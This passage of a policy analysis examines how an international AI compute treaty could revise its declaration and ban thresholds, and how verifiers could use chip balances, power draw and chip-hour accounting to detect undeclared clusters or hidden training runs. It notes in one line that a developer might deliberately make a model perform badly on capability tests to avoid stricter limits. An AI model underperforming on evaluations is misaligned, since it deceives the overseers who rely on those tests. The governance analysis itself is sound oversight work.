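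A relative threshold could cover every run that uses more than a tenth of the compute of the largest known run. This would keep the number of declarations manageable. Epoch AI projects that about 11 notable models will exceed such a threshold in 2030, compared with 235 above a fixed threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. But the relative threshold would rise with the industry's spending, even as smaller runs became more capable. It would also depend on what developers disclose. A tenth of the largest run is 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP if that run is Grok 4 and nearly 10²⁶ if it is GPT-6 Astra. A leading company that delayed reporting a larger run would keep the threshold low and force its smaller rivals to declare more. If a treaty banned runs above a fixed size, the largest lawful run would stop growing, so the threshold would stop rising too.

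Capability tests measure what governments care about more directly than training compute does. MIRI's draft would have its technical body evaluate models from monitored runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. If a model trained with 10²³ FLOP did unexpectedly well, the body would have evidence for lowering the thresholds. It could also pause a run that showed worrying abilities. The tests cannot replace a compute threshold, because a developer has to declare a run before there is a model to test. If a high score would lead to stricter limits, the developer also has a reason to delay handing over a model or to make it perform badly.

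An expiry date requires the parties to reconsider a threshold at a set time. Who gains from delay depends on what happens if they don't agree by then. If the limit lapses, a state that wants no limit can wait, but if a lower limit replaces it, states that want more room to train have to negotiate. A lower default is safer for a ban, but for a declaration threshold it could require states to register thousands of extra machines if negotiators miss the deadline.

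The last option is to let a technical body change the numbers. In MIRI's draft, the body's director-general could change the training thresholds or the cluster limit immediately if waiting would create a security risk. After 30 days, the change would need the approval of the executive council, where the United States and China could each veto it. Whichever of the two preferred the old threshold would therefore benefit from delay, since it could let the 30 days run out. Other member states would have no vote unless they joined the council.

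### How long real revisions take

A formal amendment to the Chemical Weapons Convention fails if any member state votes against it, but administrative and technical changes to the treaty's annexes, including the chemical schedules, can take a simplified route. The head of the OPCW has 60 days to evaluate a proposal, and the Executive Council must make a recommendation within 90 days of receiving it. If the Council recommends the change and no state objects in the next 90 days, the change is approved. Otherwise all member states decide at their annual conference. An approved change takes effect 180 days after the OPCW notifies them, so even an uncontroversial proposal can take about a year.

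States first used this route to change the schedules after the attack in Salisbury, England, in March 2018. The attackers poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter with a Novichok nerve agent, which was not on the schedules. Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed adding chemicals of this kind, and Russia made proposals of its own. OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020) gives the main dates:

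- 14 December 2018: the OPCW completes its evaluation of the three countries' proposal.
- 29 January 2019: it completes its evaluation of the Russian proposals.
- 27 November 2019: the conference of member states approves the changes to Schedule 1.
- 10 December 2019: the OPCW notifies member states.
- 7 June 2020: the changes take effect.

The change took effect almost 18 months after the first evaluation and 27 months after the poisoning. Novichok was illegal as a weapon throughout the delay, but a compute treaty that defined its ban by a FLOP threshold would not cover anything below that threshold until states agreed to change it. In 18 months, algorithms would become about five times more efficient if their efficiency tripled each year, and about 32 times more efficient if it grew tenfold each year.

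Article 51 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, change the 10²⁵ threshold through a delegated act, a kind of regulation that does not need a new law. The article names algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as possible reasons. Once the Commission adopts the act, the European Parliament and the member states' governments have three months to object, and either can extend that period by another three. The Commission has had this power since August 2024 but appears not to have used it.

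California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, including that of a frontier model. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. Only the legislature can change the threshold, so a company that prefers the current number can argue for it twice, first to the department and then to legislators.

| Procedure | Who decides | Time | Who can stop it |
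|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention, schedules | Executive Council, or all members if any state objects | About a year without objections; almost 18 months from first evaluation to effect in 2018–2020 | Enough members at the conference |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Three to six months for objections, after the Commission has prepared the change | European Parliament or member states' governments |
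| California's SB 53 | Legislature | Yearly recommendations, no deadline for a change | Legislature or governor |
| MIRI's draft, emergency change | Director-general | Immediate, for 30 days | United States or China |
| MIRI's draft, lasting change | Executive council | No deadline | United States or China |

Only MIRI's emergency procedure would be fast enough to stop a run on a large cluster, since 10,000 H100-equivalents can perform 10²⁴ operations in just over a day. But 30 days is a short time for two rival governments to agree on what a new algorithm can do. The parties could keep the emergency threshold in force until the council votes, and give the council perhaps six months to do so. A state that wanted to return to the old threshold would then have to argue for it in public rather than wait.

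The parties should also use different procedures for different kinds of threshold. Raising a declaration threshold because chips have become cheaper is rarely urgent, so an annual review would be enough. But lowering a training limit after an algorithmic breakthrough may be very urgent.

### Hardware that was lawful before the threshold fell

Suppose a company owns 12 H100s. Under the limit of 16 in MIRI's draft agreement, it doesn't have to declare them. If the technical body lowers the limit to 8, the company would have an undeclared cluster. The draft gives states 120 days to register their clusters, but that period starts when the agreement takes effect, so it would be long over.

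The OPCW faced the same problem in 2020. Some laboratories might already have been working with the newly listed chemicals at sites that nobody had ever had to declare. The Convention gives 30 days for facilities that exist when a state joins and requires 180 days' notice for new ones, but it sets no deadline for an existing facility that becomes declarable because the list has changed. The OPCW settled this through its guidance:

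- A state that planned to continue the work in 2021 had to declare the facility by 2 October 2020, 117 days after the change took effect.
- Declarations of past activity covered only the period from 7 June 2020, so nobody had to report work from before the change.
- Declared facilities that had already started the work could continue while their governments updated the paperwork.
- States had to notify the OPCW of transfers of the new chemicals from the first day.
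- If inspectors found the newly listed work before the deadline for reporting it, they would record it for future monitoring "without legal implications". After the deadline, they would record it as an issue that needed further attention.

A compute agreement could use most of these rules. Owners would have to declare existing chips by a set date, while new purchases would count immediately. The agreement would not penalize owners for failing to declare chips earlier, because fear of punishment would give them a good reason to hide the chips.

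The long notice period would be riskier for chips than for chemicals. States had 180 days' warning of the chemical schedule change and another 117 days to declare existing facilities. With the same 297 days, a dishonest chip owner could sell chips without records or move them in small groups to other buildings. To prevent this, the agreement could ban moving or selling chips in the affected range without permission as soon as the body announced a lower limit. Owners might then have 60 days to register them.

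A freeze works only if governments know who owns the chips. If each state already kept a national list of owners with at least four H100-equivalents, the international limit could fall from 16 to 4 without a new search. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, the lower limit would offset about 15 months of improvement. The list would have to exist beforehand, because a government that started looking after the announcement would depend on sales records and the owners' honesty.

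The 30-day emergency changes in MIRI's proposal would need their own reporting deadline. States update their registers at least every 90 days, so an emergency cut in the cluster limit could expire before any state had to report the newly covered chips. The technical body could require a brief report within a week, giving only the owner, location and number of chips.

Training runs need a different rule. Suppose the ban threshold falls from 10²⁴ to 5 × 10²³ FLOP while a developer is partway through a lawful run of 8 × 10²³ FLOP. If the treaty lets such runs finish, developers will rush to start large runs whenever they expect a cut. If the treaty stops these runs, a developer that followed the rules loses an expensive project. The parties could adapt MIRI's separate post-training limit of 10²³ FLOP by treating the unfinished model as an existing one on the day the threshold changes. The developer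 could then keep the partly trained model and train it with up to 10²³ more FLOP, or less if the parties had lowered that limit as well.

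## How scope decides which anomalies a state must explain

Changing a threshold also changes which discrepancies a state has to explain. Suppose sales records show that a country has received 4,000 more AI chips than its register lists. If the country has to declare every chip, either the register is wrong or somebody has hidden hardware. If it only has to declare clusters of more than 1,000 chips, the 4,000 unlisted chips may be in places it has no duty to report.

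An anomaly is a mismatch between what a state has declared and what the verifier observes or calculates. The state must explain it only if the agreement required the state to declare whatever could account for the mismatch. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself. That would be fair only for questions the state had agreed to answer.

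### False entries, missing entries and ambiguous signals

A false entry is the simplest anomaly. If a register lists 10,000 H100s at a site and the verifier counts 8,000, the state has to explain the difference because it declared the higher number.

A missing entry is an undeclared item above the threshold. If the threshold is 1,000 chips and the verifier finds 3,000 in a building not on the register, the state has already broken the agreement. Its explanation can only show whether the omission was accidental or deliberate.

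A signal is ambiguous if lawful, undeclared activity could explain it. A warehouse that draws 4 megawatts day and night might contain AI chips or refrigerated goods. The verifier has grounds for suspicion, but the signal does not contradict any declaration.

Correcting a false entry can still leave it unclear whether a state has broken the agreement. If the state changes its entry from 10,000 chips to 8,000, the new entry is accurate, but 2,000 chips are no longer on the register. Under a 1,000-chip threshold, they could be in two clusters that the state need not declare. A duty to declare transfers would close this gap, because the state would already have had to report where the chips went. The draft by Scher and colleagues includes such a duty, so the state would have to explain the change even if both new clusters were small.

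### What the verifier has to rule out

Baker and colleagues divide the search for undeclared computing into two tasks, which need different declarations. The verifier has to show that nobody is making large undeclared use of declared clusters, and that no large undeclared clusters exist.

To check for undeclared use, the verifier needs to know what each declared cluster did and for how long. To check for undeclared clusters, it needs a list of who owns which chips and where they are, along with records of chips entering and leaving the country. A treaty that only capped how much hardware each state could own would need only the ownership declarations.

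Evidence that could expose a secret job on a declared cluster may be useless for finding undeclared hardware. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a digital fingerprint of all data that enters or leaves a data centre. The operator could later be asked to show that its declared work matches the fingerprints, which could reveal a secret job. The paper leaves undeclared hardware out of its scope, since nobody can attach a recorder to a data centre they don't know about.

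### The chip balance

A verifier can look for undeclared clusters by adding up a country's chips:

**unexplained = received − retired − declared**

"Received" means every chip that the country had at the start or has since imported or made. "Retired" means those it has exported or destroyed. Suppose all the chips are H100s:

- Received: 52,000
- Retired: 3,000
- Declared: 45,000
- Unexplained: 52,000 − 3,000 − 45,000 = 4,000

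The sum resembles the nuclear material balance. But nuclear operators must measure nearly all their material, while a chip register leaves out clusters below the threshold, so the 4,000 unexplained chips may be lawful. The table shows the fewest lawful clusters that could hold them, and how long one such cluster, running at 8-bit precision and 50 percent utilisation, would take to perform the 10²⁴ operations that MIRI's draft bans.

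| Declaration required above | Fewest lawful clusters that could hold 4,000 chips | Time for one of them to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 chips | 1 | 2.9 days |
| 1,000 chips | 4 | 12 days |
| 100 chips | 40 | 117 days |
| 16 chips | 250 | 2 years |

Under the 1,000-chip threshold, the state could say that four companies have 1,000 chips each and that it has no duty to name them. The verifier would learn almost nothing from that answer. Under the 16-chip threshold, the state would have to claim that the chips are in at least 250 sets, all separate under the treaty's aggregation rule.

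The verifier can test that claim. If suppliers' invoices show three orders of more than 1,000 chips each, somebody must have divided them up afterwards, and there should be records of the resales. If the chips are all in one hidden hall, none of the 250 sets exists, and checking any one address would expose the lie. If half of the sets are real, five randomly chosen addresses would all be genuine only about 3 percent of the time.

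A treaty could also require a national total for small clusters, as in the illustrative schedule above. The state would then add 4,000 to its total and the balance would come to zero, but the verifier could not check the figure without the clusters' addresses.

Each term in the balance needs its own evidence. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* describes a proposed chip registry with compulsory reports of possession, transfer and decommissioning, which would supply every term. The figure for chips received should come from manufacturers and exporters, because a state that supplied every number itself could make them balance. The evidence for retired chips would include the destruction certificates that MIRI's draft requires. If the country had certificates for only 1,000 of its 3,000 retired chips, the unexplained number would rise to 6,000.

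Smuggled chips cause a different error, because the balance omits chips that nobody recorded. If smugglers brought in another 5,000, the balance would still show 4,000 unexplained. A negative balance can reveal some of these chips. If the country declared 51,000 chips instead of 45,000, the balance would be −2,000, meaning the country had declared 2,000 more chips than the records can account for. Small lawful clusters could not explain that, because leaving chips off the register makes the balance larger. Either the supply or retirement records are wrong, or chips have arrived through a channel the verifier doesn't know about.

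### A site that uses too much power

The verifier can do a similar sum for electricity. An H100 draws 700 watts, according to Scher and colleagues, or about 1 kilowatt with its supporting equipment, at the earlier figure of 10 megawatts for 10,000 chips. Suppose a state declares a site with 5,000 H100s, and the site draws 9 megawatts:

- Power the declared chips need: 5,000 × 1 kilowatt = 5 megawatts
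- Unexplained power: 9 − 5 = 4 megawatts

The extra power could run 4,000 more H100s. If the treaty counts all AI chips in a building together, the state should already have included any such chips in its entry, whether the threshold is 16 or 1,000. But the power could also be running ordinary servers, which the state had no duty to declare. Lowering the chip threshold would not remove that explanation, but requiring the state to declare the site's other large uses of electricity would. If the state declared, for instance, that ordinary servers use 3.7 megawatts, 0.3 megawatts would remain unexplained, enough for about 300 H100s.

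MIRI's draft discourages such mixed sites, and having fewer of them would also make the servers a less likely explanation. But states only have to "aim to" avoid mixed sites, so having one would not be a clear breach.

The level of detail required in a declaration also matters. The site's 5,000 H100-equivalents could consist of about 15,850 older A100s. Nvidia rates these at up to 400 watts each, so they would draw about 6.3 megawatts before cooling, compared with 3.5 megawatts for 5,000 H100s. A state that declared only the total in H100-equivalents could blame high power use on old chips. If it also had to list the chip types, the verifier could check that explanation against the list.

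A lower threshold helps very little with a building that has no declared chips. Hospitals, cold stores and paper mills use plenty of electricity and would be outside a compute agreement at any threshold. Baker and colleagues prefer to account for chips partly because large-scale AI makes up a much bigger share of AI chip use than of electricity use. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might have to visit every aluminium smelter to make sure none has become a data centre. Lowering the threshold from 1,000 chips to 16 therefore makes a gap in the chip balance much more informative, but hardly changes what inspectors can infer from an unusual electricity bill.

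### Unexplained use of declared chips

A cluster can be on the register and still do secret work. Scher and Thiergart propose that data centres keep records of what their chips do, let a verifier check them, and then show that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation. One chip running for one hour is one chip-hour. Baker and colleagues give a way to work out how many the declared work explains:

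**chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × utilisation)**

Suppose 10,000 H100s run for 30 days, which is 7.2 million chip-hours. The operator honestly declares all its work, about 2.05 × 10²⁵ operations at 8-bit precision, which it performed at 40 percent utilisation. The verifier does not know the utilisation and assumes 50 percent:

- Operations per chip-hour: 1.978 × 10¹⁵ × 3,600 × 0.50 ≈ 3.56 × 10¹⁸
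- Chip-hours explained: 2.05 × 10²⁵ ÷ (3.56 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 5.76 million
- Unexplained: 7.2 million − 5.76 million = 1.44 million

The unexplained hours would be enough for about 5.1 × 10²⁴ operations, five times MIRI's ban threshold, even though the operator has done nothing wrong. If the verifier assumed 40 percent utilisation and the operator secretly achieved 50, the error would instead hide real work. Baker and colleagues recommend assuming the best utilisation that operators can achieve in practice, and helping less efficient operators reach it.

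The operator would owe an explanation only if the agreement covered how chips are used. If the treaty required it to declare only ownership, the operator would not have reported what its chips were doing, so the verifier would have nothing to compare with the 7.2 million chip-hours.

A minimum size for declaring use creates the same difficulty as a minimum size for clusters. If a cloud company had to list only customers that used more than 10²² operations in the month, the unexplained computing could be the combined use of 513 or more smaller customers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud companies report each customer's total to the US government or accredited auditors twice a year, with billing and utilisation records as evidence. Complete totals would remove that innocent explanation but also reveal a great deal about the company's business.

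### Why the text needs stated tolerances

Inspectors can count chips exactly, but the paperwork is less reliable. An exporter may record a shipment in December that arrives in January, or a repair shop may have chips that two owners both list. Suppose the typical error (one standard deviation) is 2 percent for chips received, 10 percent for chips retired and 0.5 percent for chips declared. In the earlier example, these come to 1,040, 300 and 225 chips. If the errors are independent, they combine as follows:

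**√(1,040² + 300² + 225²) ≈ 1,106 chips**

A verifier that ignored gaps within two standard deviations would have a tolerance of about 2,200 chips, so the state would have to explain a gap of 4,000. If the error in chips received were 5 percent, the tolerance would be about 5,250 chips, and the state would not have to explain the same gap.

If the agreement doesn't specify how large a discrepancy a state may leave unexplained, the parties will argue about the limit after an anomaly appears, when each already knows which answer it wants. A hostile government could demand an explanation for five missing chips, and a dishonest one could dismiss 4,000 missing chips as a clerical error.

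But a state that knows the tolerance also knows how many chips it can hide. A hidden cluster of 2,200 H100s could perform 10²⁴ operations in a little over five days. The chip balance therefore can't enforce a 16-chip threshold by itself. The problem is worse in countries with more chips. A 2 percent error is 1,040 chips in a country that has received 52,000, but 100,000 in one that has received 5 million. A treaty should therefore cap the tolerance at a fixed number of chips as well as a percentage. To meet the cap, countries with many chips would need better records, such as serial numbers, which let the verifier identify the missing chips instead of comparing totals.

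The tolerance should apply to the running total. If it reset each year, a state could divert 2,000 chips annually without exceeding a tolerance of 2,200, and would have 10,000 after five years. Delays in paperwork need a time limit too. With register updates every 90 days, as in MIRI's draft, a gap caused by a late shipment should disappear by the next update or the one after. If it doesn't, the state needs a different explanation.

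Percentage tolerances work even less well for chip use. A cluster of 10,000 H100s has 87.6 million chip-hours in a year, and a run of 10²⁴ operations needs about 281,000 of them, or 0.3 percent. A tolerance of 1 percent would leave room for three banned runs. Yet Baker and colleagues note that Meta saw training speed vary by 1 to 2 percent with the time of day, and that utilisation can range from below 1 percent to about 90 percent depending on the work. Power meters alone could not show whether a declared cluster had carried out one banned run.

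This is a strong reason for Baker and colleagues to cover only large projects. For example, 3,000 chips running for three months would use about 7.5 percent of that cluster's annual capacity, which the verifier would be much more likely to notice. A treaty with a lower limit would need its combined tolerances for hidden chips and hidden use to fit within its buffer.

### How wide scope multiplies false alarms

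Even good checks will sometimes flag an honest facility. Suppose this happens to 1 percent of honest facilities each year, a rate chosen only for illustration because nobody has measured the real one:

- 200 facilities × 0.01 = 2 unnecessary queries a year
- 5,000 facilities × 0.01 = 50 unnecessary queries a year

If the 1 percent applied to each quarterly register instead, the totals would be 8 and 200. At the original rate, a treaty covering the estimated 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 megawatts would produce 100 to 300 unnecessary queries a year.

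The larger number of facilities also makes each query less convincing. Suppose one facility is breaking the rules and the checks have a 90 percent chance of flagging it. With 200 facilities, about 31 percent of queries would concern the real violation. With 5,000, fewer than 2 percent would. Officials who had already answered dozens of pointless queries might well treat the one about the real violation as another mistake, and a guilty state could encourage them to do so.

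The verifier could wait for two independent signals before asking a state to explain an anomaly, which would reduce false alarms but miss more real violations. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that a site may look like an ordinary building but still draw unusual amounts of power, so checking both appearance and power use narrows the search more than either check does alone. If each check wrongly flagged 1 percent of honest facilities and the errors were independent, both would flag only 0.01 percent, or one facility every two years among 5,000. But if each caught 90 percent of violations, both would catch only 81 percent.

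### Wide scope, narrow scope and a duty below the threshold

Wide scope is useful because it leaves fewer innocent explanations for an anomaly. The case for it is strongest if small clusters are dangerous. They could be, for example, if developers can spread training over many of them, as Harack and colleagues assume. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) adds that running a finished model takes relatively few chips. To be confident that nobody was running models built with banned methods, a verifier would therefore have to monitor virtually all the relevant clusters.

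The case for a narrow scope is that a verifier should ask only for what it can check. Baker and colleagues warn that checks based on sampling and approximation may not distinguish small violations from statistical noise. Wider checks are also more intrusive, since each explanation a state gives may expose commercial or military information. If a state has to explain hundreds of false alarms, rivals could learn a lot about its industry even if they find no violations.

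Wide scope works best for counting hardware, because chips are specialised, suppliers keep records and a claim about 250 small clusters can be tested. It works worst for chip use, where the error can be larger than the violation and the answers are the most sensitive. A treaty could reasonably require states to account for nearly all their chips but declare detailed use only for large clusters. Baker and colleagues still consider exactly which chips and clusters to cover an open problem, with many borderline cases.

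A treaty could also keep a high declaration threshold but add a residual duty, under which a state must answer some questions about activity below the threshold. Scher and colleagues' draft comes close to this. It lets any member raise "ambiguous situations" as well as possible violations, and requires the other state to clarify them. It does not limit these questions to hardware that the state had to declare, so replying that the clusters were too small to report would not be a sufficient answer.

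The draft is less strict about what a state must know. States must make "reasonable efforts" to monitor AI chip sales and detect new clusters above 16 H100-equivalents, which the drafters interpret as monitoring sales of more than one H100-equivalent. They chose not to require states to register every such chip because they expect few unregistered chips to remain once the larger clusters are registered. A government could therefore make reasonable efforts and still truthfully say it does not know where 4,000 chips went.

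A residual duty would be more useful if governments had to keep the records needed to explain anomalies. If each government kept the national list suggested earlier, which covers owners of at least four H100-equivalents, an unlisted owner could have at most three H100s. A government that could not find the 4,000 chips on its list would then have to claim that at least 1,334 unlisted owners had them. That would be hard to believe, because suppliers usually sell these chips in servers of eight.

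The duty also needs limits, or rivals could use it to ask about anything. It could apply only when the number of unexplained chips exceeds the tolerance and the chips would form a cluster that the state must declare if gathered in one place. With a declaration threshold of 1,000 chips and a tolerance of 2,200, a state would have to account for 4,000 missing chips but not for 1,500. The agreement could require the state to report only who has the chips, where they are and how many there are. The state could keep what they were computing private unless its answer revealed a cluster or a training run that it should have declared.
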